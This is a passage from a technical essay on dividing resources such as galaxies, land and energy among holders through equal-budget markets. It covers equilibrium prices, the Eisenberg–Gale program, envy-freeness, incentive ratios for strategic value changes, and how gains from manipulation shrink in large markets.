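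An equilibrium consists of prices and a division that together meet two conditions:

- Each holder has the best bundle it can afford.
- Holders take the whole supply of every resource that has a positive price, so anything left over is free.

For a linear holder, the first condition means that the holder spends only on the resources that give the most value per unit of money. A resource's value per unit of money is the holder's value for one unit of it divided by its price.

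### Near and far galaxies at market prices

In the near-and-far example, A values the near unit at 3 and the far unit at 1, and B has the opposite values. Suppose each unit costs 1. A gets more value for its money from near galaxies, so it spends its whole budget on them and can afford exactly the one unit that exists. B likewise buys all the far galaxies. Both conditions hold, and each holder gets a value of 3, compared with 2 under an equal split.

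No other prices work. The holders have two units of money between them and will spend it all, so the two prices must add up to 2. If near galaxies cost 1.2 and far ones 0.8, A still wants only near galaxies but can afford just five sixths of them, while B asks for 1.25 units of far galaxies. The planner would have to lower the price of near galaxies and raise the price of far ones.

The gains from the market are not always equal. In the earlier case, A assigns near galaxies 90 percent of its total value and B assigns them 80 percent. The market-clearing prices are 1.6 for near and 0.4 for far, at which B gets the same value per unit of money from either resource. This produces the division described earlier, in which A gets five eighths of the near galaxies and B gets everything else. B does no better than under an equal split, so A receives the whole benefit of trade.

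Li and Tang (2024), in *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding*, note that adjusting prices in discrete steps may not settle at an equilibrium, even if every holder is linear. They also describe a process that always does when every holder is linear. In each round, every holder divides its money among the resources in proportion to the value it got from each in the previous round, and the holders share each resource in proportion to what they spent on it. Suppose A and B start by spending half their money on each resource. Over the next three rounds, A spends 75, 90 and 96 percent of its money on near galaxies, and its total value rises from 2 to 2.5, 2.8 and 2.93.

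### The Eisenberg–Gale program

A planner that knows the holders' preferences can skip the rounds and calculate the outcome directly. In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found that for linear holders, the equilibrium solves a single optimization problem. With equal budgets, it is:

maximize log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ,

where uᵢ is holder i's utility from its bundle and the bundles together use no more of any resource than exists. If budgets differ, each logarithm is multiplied by that holder's budget.

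Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the product of the holders' utilities, so the program is Nash bargaining with every exponent k set to 1. By the earlier argument about hidden budgets, each holder therefore spends exactly one unit of money on the best bundle it can buy. If vᵢⱼ is holder i's value for a unit of resource j, and pⱼ is that resource's price, then

vᵢⱼ/pⱼ ≤ uᵢ, with equality if holder i receives any of resource j.

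The left side is the value that holder i gets per unit of money spent on resource j. Every resource in the holder's bundle therefore gives it the same value per unit of money, and no other resource would give it more.

The program also works for other utility functions of degree one, including the Cobb–Douglas and Leontief functions that economists often use. Holders with Cobb–Douglas utility spend a fixed fraction of their money on each resource, like the buyers of land and energy in the earlier example. Holders with Leontief utility need resources in fixed proportions, such as two units of matter for each unit of energy, and have no use for the excess.

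The planner must enter every utility function in its degree-one form, because any other curvature would implicitly make budgets unequal again. The market uses only each holder's ranking of bundles, so curvature doesn't affect the result.

Xu and colleagues show that in a linear market, equilibrium prices and utilities always exist and are unique. Each holder gets the same utility in every solution of the program, because a mixture of two solutions with different utilities would have a higher sum of logarithms than either. These utilities determine the prices through the equation above. The bundles may not be unique. For instance, if A and B had the same values, either could take more near galaxies and fewer far ones at the same total cost without changing either holder's utility. The fastest exact method that Xu and colleagues describe, by James Orlin, takes a number of steps that grows roughly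 with the fourth power of the combined number of holders and resources.

### No envy

In this literature, one holder envies another if it would prefer the other's bundle to its own. No holder envies another in an equal-budget market. If holders A and B each have one unit of money, B's bundle costs at most one unit, so A could have bought it. A chose a different bundle, so A likes its own at least as much.

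The proof depends on the budgets being equal. *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory* (Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia, 2025) gives an example in which two people with the same tastes trade two goods. One starts with 2 units of the first good and 1 of the second, and the other starts with 1 unit of each. After they trade at market prices, the richer person has 7/4 units of the first good and 7/6 of the second, and the poorer person has 5/4 and 5/6. The poorer person envies the richer one, even though both bought the best bundle they could afford.

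### Stronger desires buy nothing extra

Suppose A multiplies all its values by 10, so that near galaxies are worth 30 to it and far ones 10. Its ranking of bundles stays the same, so its best affordable bundle at any prices does too. The old prices still clear the market, and everyone gets what they got before. The Eisenberg–Gale program also yields the same allocation as before, since it is scale invariant like Nash's rule.

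Suppose a rule instead gave each resource to whoever reported the highest value for it. With its original values, A would get only the near galaxies. If A multiplied its values by 10, it would get everything, because it would then value the far galaxies at 10, compared with B's 3.

A holder cannot gain by splitting into several holders either, provided they must share its budget. Xu and colleagues point out that if two buyers with the same values take over one buyer's budget, the original buyer could have received their combined bundles.

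A holder can still change how much it wants some resources relative to others, but this can make it better off by its original values only if the change moves prices.

### The equal-split floor

Each of n holders has one unit of money, so together they can spend at most n. At market-clearing prices, they buy all of every resource that has a positive price, so the whole stock costs at most n. An equal share of every resource therefore costs at most n/n = 1, which every holder can afford. A holder that buys a different bundle must like it at least as much as the equal share.

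This argument holds regardless of what the other holders want or why. Even if they all changed their values together to drive up the price of near galaxies, A could still buy half of each resource in the two-holder example, or one hundredth of each with 100 holders. B might be able to push A below the 3 it gets in the example, but never below 2.

Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, calls this guarantee the equal-division lower bound. Other economists call divisions that meet it "individually rational from equal division", but Thomson avoids that phrase because it implies that agents are entitled to an equal division, which may not be legitimate to assume. Here the parties explicitly adopt that entitlement at the start.

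### Starting from equal fractions

The planner can get the same results without artificial money by giving each holder an equal fraction of every resource and letting them trade at common prices. At any prices, the holders' initial shares have the same market value, so they all have the same amount to spend. Doubling every price doubles both what holders earn from selling and what they pay, so only relative prices matter. The planner can therefore scale the prices so that each holder's initial share is worth 1. Each holder can then afford the same bundles as in the equal-budget market and makes the same choices, so the same prices clear the market.

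In the near-and-far example, equal prices lead A and B to make the half-unit swap described earlier. Splitting resources equally and then allowing free competitive trade is therefore the same as running an equal-budget market.

This holds only if the trade is competitive. Suppose there are three units of each resource and three holders, A, B and C, and that A and C have the same values. Each holder starts with one unit of each resource, a bundle worth 4 to them. A and B meet first and swap one for one, so A has two near units and B has two far units, and each values their new bundle at 6. C still has a bundle worth 4 and envies A, but B has no near units left to sell, and A and C have no reason to trade with each other.

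At market-clearing prices, a near unit costs twice as much as a far one. A and C each get 1.5 near units, worth 4.5 to each of them, and B gets all three far units, worth 9 to B. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues cite a stronger result by Feldman and Kirman (1974), that trade starting from equal shares can leave envy even when no group could do better by trading only among themselves. A planner who wants the guarantees of an equal-budget market therefore needs a central exchange with one set of prices, because private deals can leave some holders envying others.

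### Varian, Dworkin and Weller

Duncan Foley introduced the no-envy test to the economics literature in 1967, although Thomson notes that Jan Tinbergen had described it in 1953 and traced it to conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. An equal split passes the test but may be inefficient. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) defines a fair division as one that is both envy-free and efficient. A market that starts from equal fractions produces such a division.

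Equal budgets aren't always necessary for a division to be efficient and envy-free. In the earlier example of scholars and prodigals, prodigals had twice the budget, yet neither group wanted the other's bundle. But Hervés-Beloso and colleagues quote a later result of Varian's that when preferences vary continuously across the population, efficient and envy-free divisions require equal wealth. This closely resembles Hammond's result about strategyproof rules. If nobody can move prices and the rule treats people with the same values alike, an agent that adopts someone else's values gets a bundle like theirs, so it gains by copying those values exactly when it envies that person.

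The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the idea in a 1981 essay on what it means to give people equal shares of resources. In his example, shipwreck survivors divide up an island by giving everyone the same number of clamshells and auctioning everything they find. The auction ends when nobody would trade their bundle for anyone else's. According to an *Editors' Note* to Varian's later assessment of the essay, Dworkin's ideal relies heavily on the work of Foley and Varian.

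The envy test alone cannot justify the auction, since dividing every resource evenly would also pass it. Pomona College's lecture notes *Dworkin on equality* (2014) summarize Dworkin's further argument that the price of a bundle reflects what other people give up when someone takes it. A small apartment in Manhattan and a large farm can therefore be equal shares if other people want the apartment's location as much as the farmland. On this view, B's 9 and A's 4.5 in the three-holder example are also equal shares, because B wants something that nobody else is bidding for.

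The Pomona College notes also describe a professor's point that two sets of prices, leading to different divisions, could both pass the envy test, so the idea of an equal share may be indeterminate. This cannot happen with equilibrium prices in a linear market, because they are unique. Where there are several equilibria, the parties would need to agree in advance on how to choose among them, or holders could manipulate that choice too.

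In 1985, Dietrich Weller extended the equal-budget market to a resource that varies from point to point, like the strip of space in the previous section. He proved that the strip can always be divided and priced so that each holder spends the same amount and nobody could get more value for their money elsewhere. Suppose the strip runs from 0 to 1, and A's value per unit of length falls steadily from 2 to 0 while B's rises from 0 to 2. A gets the near half and B the far half, each worth 3/4 of the whole strip to its owner. If each holder has a budget of 1, the price per unit of length is about 2.67 at either end and falls to 1.33 in the middle, because neither holder especially wants the middle.

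Weller's theorem allows a share to consist of many scattered pieces. If each share must be one connected piece, an equilibrium may not exist.

### What the market assumes

The results above assume that a resource, such as a galaxy, benefits only its owner, and that nobody cares what the others have. Xu and colleagues study cases where people value a good less if others own a large part of it. Suppose ten holders with the same values share one unit of a good, and each gets value equal to the quantity it owns times its fraction of the total. Equal budgets give each holder a tenth of the good, worth 1/100, for a total value of 1/10, whereas a single owner would get a value of 1.

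Resources must also be divisible. If two holders with one unit of money each want the same indivisible object, both can afford it at any price up to 1 and neither can afford it at a higher price, so no price clears the market.

The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists also require convex preferences, meaning that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either one. Without convexity, there may be no equilibrium. For example, two holders with one unit of money each divide four near units and two far units. Each holder can use either kind but not both, so its utility is the larger of its two quantities. If the prices differ, both holders want only the cheaper kind, and the other kind goes unsold. If the prices are the same, each unit must cost 1/3 for the holders' money to buy the whole stock, and each holder then wants three units of a single kind. There are too few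 near units for both holders to get three, and too few far units for even one to.

Finally, no holder should be satiated, meaning so satisfied that nothing more would benefit it. This assumption guarantees efficiency. Suppose another division made one holder better off and none worse off. That holder's new bundle must cost more than its budget, or the holder would have bought it already. Every other holder's new bundle must cost at least that holder's budget, since otherwise the holder could have bought it plus a little extra and been better off. The new bundles would then cost more than all the budgets combined, but the whole stock costs only that much, so no such division is possible.

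If a holder can be satiated, the "little extra" may be worth nothing to it, and the proof fails. Suppose A needs only a tenth of the near galaxies and has no use for anything else, while B has the same values as before. With both prices at 1, A might buy all the near galaxies, because it can afford them and likes that bundle as much as any other. Nine tenths of them would go to waste. The planner can prevent this by requiring satisfied holders to take the cheapest of their favorite bundles. A then buys the tenth it needs, and B gets everything else, which is worth 3.9 to it instead of 3. The no-envy guarantee and the equal-split floor still hold, even though A leaves most of its money unspent. A could spend the rest if it came to want more galaxies, but the extra ones would be worth nothing by its original values.

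## How can a holder with a fixed budget still gain by changing its values?

When one holder in an equal-budget market changes its values, its budget stays the same, but the market-clearing prices can change (the price effect).

A holder can gain by coming to want less of the resource that only it buys and more of the resources its rivals buy. The resource it originally favored then becomes cheaper. Since nobody else was buying that resource, the holder can still get all of it and spend the money it saves on other things.

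### Making near galaxies cheaper

In the near-and-far example, where each holder values its favorite unit at 3 and the other at 1, both units cost 1 and each holder buys its favorite.

Suppose A's values change so that a near unit is worth just over a third as much to it as a far unit. At the old prices, both holders would want only far galaxies. The price of near galaxies must fall to just over a third of the price of far ones before A will buy them again. The two prices still add up to 2, so near galaxies end up at about 0.5 and far ones at about 1.5. B still prefers far galaxies at these prices, but its money now buys only two thirds of them. A gets all the near galaxies for 0.5 and spends its other 0.5 on the remaining third of the far ones.

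By its original values, A now has 3 + 1/3, a gain of 11 percent. B falls from 3 to 2, its equal-split floor. B loses three times as much as A gains because it values the far galaxies that changed hands three times as highly as A does.

Whether A gains depends on how far it changes its values. If A comes to value a near unit at r times a far unit, with r between 1/3 and 1, it gets all the near galaxies and a fraction (1 − r)/2 of the far ones. If r is above 1, A gains nothing, because it still spends its whole budget on near galaxies at equal prices. If r is below 1/3, A ends up worse off. B then has the stronger relative preference for near galaxies, so B gets all of them and a third of the far ones. A gets the other two thirds of the far galaxies, worth only 0.67 by its original values. The equal-split floor doesn't prevent this loss, because it protects holders only according to the values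 they have at the time of the division.

*Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) gives a similar example of a buyer who lies. Two buyers have different favorite goods, and each values its favorite at 10 and the other good at 3. One buyer claims to value its favorite only a third as much as the other good, which raises its payoff from 10 to 11 and lowers its rival's from 10 to 6.67.

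Actually changing its values benefits A only if its successor's use of the galaxies is more than 90 percent as good, by A's original values, as A's own use would have been. That may be easy, because A needs to change only where it prefers to work. An agent that wants gardens could come to prefer planting them in far galaxies, and it would still plant them in the near galaxies it owns. The successor wouldn't trade those near galaxies to B, because it would want just over a third of a far unit for each near unit, and B would give at most a third.

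### A smoother example

Holders with linear utility switch abruptly from one resource to another, which is why A's gain in the last example vanishes if A changes its values slightly too much. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with Cobb–Douglas utility and two resources, here called land and energy. A's utility is land^(1/4) · energy^(3/4), so it spends a quarter of its money on land and the rest on energy. B's weights are reversed. Both resources cost 1, and each holder gets three quarters of its favorite and a quarter of the other. Each has a utility of about 0.570.

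Now A comes to want both resources equally and spends half its money on each. The price of land rises to 1.25 and the price of energy falls to 0.75. A gets two fifths of the land and two thirds of the energy, which is worth about 0.587 by its original values. The value of B's share to B falls to about 0.518, so B loses three times as much as A gains.

A can do slightly better with a smaller change. Suppose it spends a fraction w of its money on land. B spends 3/4 on land and 1/4 on energy, so land costs w + 3/4 and energy costs 5/4 − w. A therefore gets w/(w + 3/4) of the land and (1 − w)/(5/4 − w) of the energy. As w rises, the extra land raises the logarithm of A's original utility at the rate

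(1/4) · (3/4) / [w(w + 3/4)],

and the lost energy lowers it at the rate

(3/4) · (1/4) / [(1 − w)(5/4 − w)].

A's best w makes these rates equal. Their numerators are the same, so w(w + 3/4) = (1 − w)(5/4 − w), which simplifies to 3w = 5/4, or w = 5/12 (about 0.417). A's utility is then about 0.592, nearly 4 percent higher than before, and B's is about 0.531.

A doesn't need to be this precise, since it gains from any w between its original 0.25 and about 0.59. A small change nearly always helps because the loss from spending in slightly the wrong proportions is tiny compared with the effect on prices. In a Cobb–Douglas market, a holder can gain by shifting some spending toward any resource of which the others hold a larger fraction. With equal budgets, the only holder that can't do this is one that buys exactly an equal share of every resource. So every holder that benefits from the market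 also has a reason to change its values.

### When both holders change

B has the same incentive as A. Suppose both adjust until neither can gain by a further change. By symmetry, A spends the same fraction w on land as B spends on energy, so both prices return to 1. Balancing the same two effects as before gives

(1/4) · (1 − w)/w = (3/4) · w/(1 − w),

so (1 − w)² = 3w² and w = 1/(1 + √3), about 0.366. Each holder's original utility is then about 0.553, less than the 0.570 they had at the start. Neither gets a better price, but both now buy in the wrong proportions. An equal split would give each of them 0.5, so they lose about a quarter of what they had gained from the market. Yet A can't escape by returning to its original values alone, since that would lower its utility to 0.541.

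If both had only lied about their values, A could later swap some of its land for some of B's energy, and both would be back at 0.570. Holders whose values have really changed don't want that trade, so the loss is permanent.

Linear holders can do much worse if they change at the same time without anticipating each other. Suppose A comes to value near galaxies half as much as far ones. If B stayed the same, this would raise the worth of A's share, by A's original values, from 3 to 3.25. But B also changes, and comes to value far galaxies half as much as near ones. Both prices stay at 1, but A now buys all the far galaxies and B buys all the near ones. Each successor is content with its share, but by their original values both holders have fallen from 3 to 1, half of what they would have had under an equal split.

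### Limits on the gain

Chen, Deng and Zhang (2011), in *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market?*, introduced the incentive ratio, which is the largest factor by which an agent can increase its utility by misreporting its preferences in any market of a given kind, while the other agents' reports stay fixed. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The ratio also limits the gain from strategic value modification, because an agent never gains more by actually changing its values than by pretending to have changed them.

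Chen and colleagues give results for markets with fixed budgets. *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets* (2012) had already established the limits on a holder's gain for linear and Cobb–Douglas utility.

| Utility functions | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|
| Linear, and others with gross substitutes | 2 |
| Cobb–Douglas | e^(1/e), about 1.445 |
| Leontief (fixed proportions) | 2 |
| Piecewise linear | No limit |

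Gross substitutes means that when one resource becomes more expensive, a holder never wants less of another. All three finite limits are tight, meaning that in some markets a holder can get arbitrarily close to them. By contrast, *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) finds no limit even for linear, Cobb–Douglas and Leontief utility when agents own particular goods instead of money.

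For gross substitutes and utility functions of degree one, Chen and colleagues prove a stricter limit of 2 minus the holder's fraction of all the money, or 1.5 with two equal budgets. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) gives an example of how a holder can approach this limit. Suppose B wants only far galaxies and A values both kinds equally, at 1 per unit. If A keeps its values, it buys the near galaxies and B buys the far ones. If A changes its values so that it barely values near galaxies, their price falls almost to zero, but A still gets them all because B doesn't want them. A then spends nearly all its money on far galaxies and gets almost half of them, so what it holds is worth almost 1.5 by its original values, up from 1.

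With 100 equal budgets, the limit is 1.99. Suppose A values one region at 1 percent of the total stock, while the other 99 holders value it at 0.01 percent. With its original values, A spends its whole budget on the region and does no better than under an equal split. If A comes to value the region only slightly more than the others do, it can buy the region with about 1 percent of its budget and spend the rest on everything else. A is then 98 percent better off by its original values.

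For Cobb–Douglas utility, the worst case is a holder that spends a fraction α of its money on a resource that many others also buy, and the rest on one that almost nobody else wants. If it shifts nearly all its money to the popular resource, the price there barely changes, so it gets about 1/α times as much. A tiny bid still wins nearly all of the unpopular resource. The holder's utility rises by a factor of (1/α)^α, which peaks at e^(1/e) when α is 1/e, or about 37 percent.

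The limit of 2 for a fixed list of resources also holds for a resource that varies from point to point, like the strip of space discussed earlier. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) prove this in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*. With such a resource, an agent can also lie about where its values change.

These ratios also limit how much of its original purpose an agent can give up without ending up worse off. If a holder can at most double its utility, it loses from any change that makes its successor use a given bundle less than half as well, judged by the original values. With two equal budgets and a limit of 1.5, the successor must use the bundle at least two thirds as well for the holder to avoid a loss.

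### Why a linear holder can at most double its utility

The proof by Chen and colleagues is simplest for a linear holder. Suppose A has one unit of money and gets utility u if it keeps its original values. At the original prices, no resource gives A more than u per unit of money, so a bundle that would have cost c at those prices is worth at most c · u to A. So it is enough to show that A's new bundle would have cost at most 2 at the original prices.

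First, A now spends at most 1 on the resources in the new bundle whose prices have not fallen. Their original prices were no higher, so they would have cost at most 1 at those prices too.

For the resources whose prices have fallen, gross substitutes implies that the other holders together spend at least as much as they did before. The total price of the supply of these resources can therefore have fallen by no more than the amount A has cut its spending on them. At the original prices, A's portion would have cost what A spends on it now plus the price reductions on that portion. This sum is at most what A used to spend on these resources, which was at most 1.

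The whole bundle would therefore have cost at most 2. To get close to 2, A must pay almost nothing to keep nearly everything it used to buy, then spend nearly its whole budget on other resources that were almost as good a deal at the original prices. A could do both because of the region that only it cared about.

### Values that level off

The proof fails if the other holders spend less on a resource when it becomes cheaper. This can happen when they need a certain amount of some other resource and care much less about any more than that. Chen and colleagues give an example in which such holders let a manipulator with a tiny budget gain without limit. The same effect occurs when there are many holders with equal budgets.

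Suppose 100 holders divide one unit of land and one unit of energy. One of them, A, values both equally. Each of the other 99 values energy 199 times as much as land until it has about 1 percent of the energy, and values both equally after that. If A keeps its original values, land and energy both cost 50, and A can buy 2 percent of either.

A now changes its values so that it values energy almost 199 times as much as land. The price of energy rises to about 99.5 and the price of land falls to about 0.5. The others now need nearly all their money to buy enough energy, so they stop buying land. A buys nearly all the land with half its budget and spends the other half on a little energy. By its original values, A is about 50 times better off.

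Each of the other holders loses only about half a percent by its own values, because it already had nearly everything it cared about. Holders who care little about getting more once they have enough are therefore easy to exploit, though they may barely notice the loss. In this example, anyone else who wanted the land would be affected much more.

The limit of 2 is therefore least reliable when many holders have urgent but limited needs. Such needs could be common in a long-term division, since people may care much more about having enough for themselves and their families than about anything beyond that.

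### What holders lose when everyone adapts

Holders that need resources in fixed proportions can lose everything they gained from the market. Suppose A needs two units of land for each unit of energy, and B needs the reverse. With equal budgets and one unit of each resource, A gets two thirds of the land and one third of the energy, enough for 1/3 of a unit of output, and B produces the same amount.

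If A comes to need land and energy in the ratio 3 to 2, the price of land falls to zero. A then gets three quarters of the land and half of the energy, enough to produce 3/8 under its original needs. B's output falls to 1/4, which is what it would produce under an equal split.

In *The Fisher Market Game*, Brânzei, Chen and colleagues (2014) prove that once every such holder claims to need all resources in equal amounts, no one can gain by a further change. The market then gives everyone an equal split, so A and B each produce 1/4 instead of 1/3. Neither can do better by changing alone, because as long as B wants equal amounts of both resources, its equal-split floor guarantees it half of each, which leaves at most half of each for A.

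The loss can be greater with more holders. Brânzei and colleagues measure it by the geometric mean of the holders' utilities, which an equal-budget market maximizes when everyone is honest. With n Leontief holders, this mean can fall as low as 1/n of its honest level in an equilibrium where all of them act strategically. This can happen if each holder needs one resource that the others barely use. Each gets nearly all of that resource if everyone is honest, but only 1/n of it if they all claim to need every resource equally.

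For linear holders, the same paper shows that in such an equilibrium the geometric mean never falls below half its honest level, though it can fall by a factor of about 1.445. The paper also proves that every holder with a concave utility function gets at least its equal-split floor, measured by its true values. This guarantee applies only in equilibrium, so it doesn't rule out the accidental swap of near and far galaxies described above.

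Adsul and colleagues find that when two linear buyers reach an equilibrium, no other division would help one without hurting the other. In the near-and-far example, the equilibria range from 3.33 for A and 2 for B to 2 for A and 3.33 for B. A does best when both report B's true values, and vice versa. With three buyers, an equilibrium can be wasteful. In one from the paper, a buyer gets 6.75 when another division would give it 7.5 without hurting anyone.

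Like Sobel's equilibria, these results for linear buyers may not apply when buyers really change their values, because the model breaks ties using values the buyers would no longer have. *The Fisher Market Game* calls such a rule "somewhat artificial", because whoever runs the market doesn't know the buyers' true values.

Brânzei, Chen and colleagues also compare the sum of utilities in the worst equilibrium with the highest possible sum. With n holders, the ratio can fall to roughly 1/√n for Cobb–Douglas utility, 1/n for Leontief utility, and somewhere between the two for linear utility. But these figures can overstate the harm from manipulation, because they include losses that occur even if nobody manipulates anything. In one of their examples, 10 enthusiasts each want a different resource, and another 100 holders value all 10 resources equally. Each holder would get a utility of 1 from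 owning all 10 resources. Honest holders with equal budgets have a total utility of about 1.8, while giving each resource to its enthusiast would produce a total of 10. This loss comes from giving the other 100 holders the same budgets as the enthusiasts.

### How much a holder needs to know

Adsul and colleagues conclude that buyers in such markets will rarely act on their true preferences. Chen and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the worst cases are rare and that a manipulator needs to know everyone else's preferences and budgets and then work out its best strategy. Bei and colleagues make a similar argument about the information and computation required.

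Chen and colleagues also simulated markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods. They tried 1,000 random misreports in each market, and the best of them raised the agent's utility by at most 15 percent. In some cases, they found no profitable misreport. These results probably understate what a well-informed agent could gain, because it would choose its misreport deliberately.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies a related problem in which voters divide a budget among shared projects. Choosing the division that maximizes the product of the voters' utilities again has an incentive ratio of 2. In the paper's experiments, at least one voter could almost always gain by lying, but never by much. The paper suggests that the gain may not justify the effort of learning other people's preferences.

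This argument is weaker when agents' values are open to inspection, because each agent can then learn the other agents' values. Equal budgets are public by design, and for standard utility functions a computer can quickly find the equilibrium. An agent could therefore simulate the market with many candidate values before choosing which to adopt.

The holder may not need to inspect the others at all. If it has Cobb–Douglas preferences, it needs to know only how much the others spend in total on each resource, which it can work out by subtracting its own spending from the prices. The effort this takes doesn't grow with the stakes, so a 4 percent gain that might not matter to someone buying groceries would justify a great deal of research if it were 4 percent of a large number of galaxies.

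However, transparency cannot raise the gain above the proven limits, because those limits hold even for a manipulator that knows everything about the other holders. Transparency also lets rivals respond. Suppose A comes to value near galaxies 0.34 times as much as far ones. If B does nothing, A gets 3.33 and B gets 2.01, measured by each holder's original values. If B then changes its own ratio from 1/3 to 0.35, B gets all the near galaxies. By the same measure, B's outcome falls only slightly, to about 1.98, while A's falls to about 0.68.

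B would have to take a small loss to do this. If A's change is visible and irreversible, B's best response by its original values is to keep them and accept 2.01. If B commits first, their positions are reversed. Inspection therefore favors whoever can commit first, as in bargaining.

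## Does the gain disappear when there are many holders?

In the land-and-energy example, A could make itself 3.8 percent better off by coming to want more land, because it controlled half the money in the market. Suppose instead there are 20 holders, ten with A's tastes and ten with B's, and ten units of each resource. Both prices are still 1. If one A-type holder changes its values and the other 19 keep theirs, it can gain at most about 0.02 percent.

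| Holders | Best fraction to spend on land | Gain by original values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 26.0% | 0.024% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 0.0009% |

Going from 10 holders to 100 divides the gain by about 100, so the gain falls roughly with the square of the number.

To see why, let there be N holders, half of each type, and N/2 units of each resource. Suppose one A-type holder raises the fraction of its money that it spends on land from 1/4 to 1/4 + d, where d is small. The price of land rises by 2d/N and the price of energy falls by 2d/N. The holder puts three quarters of its money into energy and only one quarter into land, so the new prices raise the logarithm of its original utility by

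(3/4 − 1/4) · 2d/N = d/N.

Against this, the holder now buys in the wrong proportions. At fixed prices, the logarithm of its original utility varies with the fraction w spent on land as (1/4) log w + (3/4) log(1 − w). This curve is flat at w = 1/4, where its second derivative is −16/3, so a small change costs about (8/3)d². The net gain is therefore about

d/N − (8/3)d²,

which is largest when d = 3/(16N) and then equals 3/(32N²). One factor of N appears because each holder moves prices less in a bigger market. The other appears because a holder with less influence should also change its values less.

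With 20 holders, A benefits from really changing its values only if its successor uses the resources at least about 99.98 percent as well as A would have, judged by A's original values. The damage when everyone adapts also shrinks as the number of holders grows. If all N holders make the best small change, prices stay at 1 and each holder loses about 3/(32N²), which is as much as one of them would have gained by changing alone.

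### Rivals matter more than numbers

Having many holders does not remove the gain if only one of them wants a particular resource. In an earlier example with 100 holders, A became 98 percent better off because it was the only one with a strong interest in a certain region. Adding more holders who don't care about the region would leave that gain almost unchanged.

Suppose instead that there are two copies of the whole market, with 200 holders, two such regions, and two holders who have A's original values. If one of those two stops bidding for the regions, the other buys both. The manipulator does best by lowering its interest only partway, so that it spends about 41 percent of its budget on the regions. Its gain then falls from 98 percent to about 17 percent. With ten copies of the market, the gain is about 2.6 percent.

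The gain declines more slowly here than in the land-and-energy example. At the original prices, A got exactly as much value per unit of money from the rest of the stock as from the region, so it could move part of its spending without losing value. The gain therefore falls only in inverse proportion to the number of copies.

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, prove that, in general, the most any one consumer can gain by manipulating prices goes to zero as the number of copies of the economy grows. The same holds when an economy grows in other ways, provided it approaches a limit at which small changes in what people report cause only small changes in equilibrium prices.

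Duplicating the market removes the gain even in the earlier case where a holder, A, made itself 50 times better off. In that case, 99 other holders urgently needed nearly all of the energy, and A could buy up the small amount to spare. Five copies of that market have five times as much spare energy. One holder cannot buy all of it even with its whole budget, so it cannot move the price.

### Where the large-market results fail

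The condition about small changes matters when demand exactly matches supply. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) gives the example of an auction in which everyone pays the same price. There are two objects per bidder, and every bidder but one will certainly ask for two objects at up to $100 each. If the last bidder does the same, the price is $100. If it asks for only one, an object is left over and the price drops to zero, however many bidders there are.

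The number of different preferences agents can have also matters. According to *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies* (Jackson and Kremer, 2003), two papers from 1992 show that truthful reporting is exactly optimal in large market economies when the list of possible preferences is finite. If the list is not finite, problems can arise unless the theory also restricts what agents believe about one another.

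The land-and-energy example helps explain why a finite list matters. Suppose holders can change the fraction they spend on land only in steps of 5 percentage points. With eight holders, moving from 25 to 30 percent still makes A about 0.02 percent better off. With ten, the same step leaves A about 0.1 percent worse off, because its influence on prices has shrunk while its loss from buying in the wrong proportions has not. A then does best to keep its values unchanged. An agent that can rewrite its values freely has no minimum step, so it can always look for a smaller change that still benefits it.

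### Strategyproofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish propose a standard that tolerates both small gains and rare exceptions. It applies to rules that treat agents alike, with a finite list of possible preferences and utilities between 0 and 1. Let m be a probability distribution that gives every preference on the list some chance of appearing. Let φⁿ(t, m) be the lottery over bundles that an agent faces if it reports preference t and the other n − 1 reports are independent random draws from m. A rule is strategyproof in the large if, for every such m and every ε > 0, there is some n₀ such that, whenever n ≥ n₀,

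u_t(φⁿ(t, m)) ≥ u_t(φⁿ(t′, m)) − ε

for all preferences t and t′. In words, an agent with preference t can expect to gain at most ε by reporting t′ instead, once the market is large enough.

This standard is weaker than ordinary strategyproofness, which rules out any gain, in a market of any size, whatever the others report. It assumes an agent knows how common each preference is but not exactly who will report what. The auction meets the standard because an agent that doesn't know the other bids has almost no chance of submitting the bid that changes the price.

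Equal-budget markets also pass, because they are free of envy. Azevedo and Budish split the gain from a lie into two parts. The first comes from A claiming B's preferences and receiving the kind of bundle that B gets, with the overall pattern of reports held fixed. This cannot benefit A, because A doesn't envy B. The second comes from A's effect on that pattern, and it shrinks as the market grows. Similarly, one coin toss among a million could decide whether heads or tails wins, but it barely changes the odds of either result. With n agents, their upper bound on the gain falls slightly more slowly than 1/√n, so halving the bound takes a little over four times as many agents. The bound covers every envy-free rule, and the gain can fall much faster, as in the land-and-energy example.

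Jackson and Kremer prove a partial converse. Suppose a rule treats people with the same preferences and public characteristics alike, and its outcomes settle into a stable pattern as the population grows. If people still have good reason to be honest after learning more about the general state of the world, then envy between people with the same public characteristics must vanish in the limit. Otherwise, people could gain by imitating those they envy. A large population therefore does not by itself protect a rule that creates lasting envy.

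Some practical evidence suggests that a market need not be enormous for the gain to be small. Azevedo and Budish cite studies of government bond auctions in which everyone pays the same price. Bidders hardly understated what they were willing to pay, even when there were as few as 13 of them. When the Wharton School adopted a market for allocating courses, it told students in the training manual, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

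The standard offers less protection when values can be inspected, because a holder may then know that demand is about to match supply exactly. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that nearly all the rules that meet their standard would fail a stricter one that requires gains to become small whatever the other agents report. When values can be inspected, the better safeguard is therefore a market where small changes in demand cannot cause large changes in price.

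### Holders who change together

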